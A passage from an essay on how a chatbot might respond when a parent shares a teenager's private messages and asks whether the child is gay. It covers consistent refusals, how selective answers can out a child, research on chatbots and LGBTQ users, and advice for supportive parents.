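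The assistant suggests that the father ask his daughter what she wants before he tells her how much he loved his own confirmation, because she may find it harder to say no after hearing that. He doesn't have to pretend that her faith is unimportant to him. The assistant also discusses danger signs, such as lost sleep, separately from the confirmation, because he might otherwise mistake them for a spiritual problem or see a wish to wait as a medical one.

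### How such a reply goes wrong

If an assistant lectures a mother that reading her teenager's private messages is a serious breach of trust, it may be right, but she came for help and will probably close the chat and read the rest of the messages herself. If there is something dangerous in them, she will have missed the advice she needed.

An assistant can easily hint at the answer by accident. If it has read the boy's account of a crush on another boy, it might add that he will need his mother's love "now more than ever", or recommend a group for parents of gay children, such as PFLAG. That recommendation would be helpful if the assistant gave it to every parent who asked this question, but if it gives it only to some, it is effectively answering them.

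The assistant can also go wrong by assuming that the parent is hostile. A warning not to throw her son out would insult a mother who had been wondering how to make him feel welcome, and a hostile mother would learn from it that the assistant had found something she might punish. But if the assistant assumed every mother was supportive and urged her to get her son talking, some boys would confide in someone who would hurt them.

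Chatbots have sometimes overlooked the circumstances of LGBTQ users. Participants in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024) used chatbots to rehearse coming out, but the chatbots sometimes assumed that the people in a participant's life were accepting when they weren't. In *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (2024), ChatGPT's answers to queer young people were supportive but mostly long and generic. When one boy said he was from Afghanistan, ChatGPT didn't mention that gay people can face the death penalty there.

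Those models are old, and the people asking were not parents. There seems to be no published study of the advice chatbots give to parents of LGBTQ children, let alone to parents who only suspect their child is LGBTQ. The two replies above are therefore proposals that nobody has tested on a real family.

### When a refusal sounds like a yes

A mother may reasonably think that if her son were straight, the assistant would just say so. Refusing only some of the time can therefore out a child, so the assistant has to refuse even when the messages are full of a boy's feelings for his girlfriend. Similarly, when American intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny that requested records exist, the answer protects a secret only if they also give it when they have nothing to hide.

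Refusing every parent who asks can do harm. A father who wrongly suspects his son may be close to throwing him out, and a believable "no" might protect the boy. But if the assistant said "no" to some fathers, it would expose the sons of those who didn't get that answer. It can still tell the father that throwing out a 15-year-old would put the boy in danger, whatever the reason for the quarrel.

If an assistant always refuses, its refusal carries no information about the child, but it can still mislead a parent who doesn't know that. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 25% chance that her son is gay. She believes that the assistant always refuses when a boy is gay, but only half the time when he isn't. A refusal therefore doubles her odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and she now thinks the chance is 40%.

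People tend to assume the worst about silence. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton found that people often judged someone who declined to answer an embarrassing question more harshly than someone who admitted to bad behaviour. An assistant that won't guess isn't hiding its own secrets, so the effect may be weaker here, but a suspicious parent is probably especially likely to infer something from its silence.

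The words "whatever the messages contain" are meant to prevent this, and they work only if they are true. A sceptical mother might test the assistant by pasting in her husband's messages and asking whether he is gay. If it says he is obviously straight, she will take its refusal to answer about her son as a yes. The rule therefore has to cover everyone, including people whose orientation seems harmless to mention.

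A company could make leaks less likely by splitting the work between two models. One would receive only the mother's question and write the refusal and general advice, so it couldn't hint at anything in the messages. The other would read the messages and report only signs of danger. That report could still reveal the trait when the danger is connected to it, and the advice would be less personal, so this wouldn't suit every conversation. Publishing the rule would also help, because a mother who knew that everyone gets the same refusal would have less reason to treat it as a clue.

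### The mother who only wants to support him

Some parents ask because they want to be kind, and the refusal can seem pointless to them. A mother may well be telling the truth when she writes that her brother is gay, that she would be delighted either way, and that she just wants to stop her son worrying.

The mother can do much of what she wants without knowing whether her son is gay. She can talk warmly about her brother's wedding, ask the school what it does about homophobic bullying, and mention that her son can bring home whoever he likes. The assistant can help her find words that don't sound like an attempt to make him confess something, since a boy who suddenly hears about gay relatives at every meal will guess what she is thinking. One remark, made when the subject comes up naturally, is probably better than repeated hints.

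Waiting won't work for every child. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that some teenagers have told researchers they would share information only if their parents asked for it. A shy boy and a mother who waits for him to speak could both wait for years. If they normally talk easily, she might reasonably ask him once whether there is someone he likes, and tell him he can keep the answer to himself. If he shrugs, she should leave it there, and the assistant shouldn't help her look through his messages for an answer.
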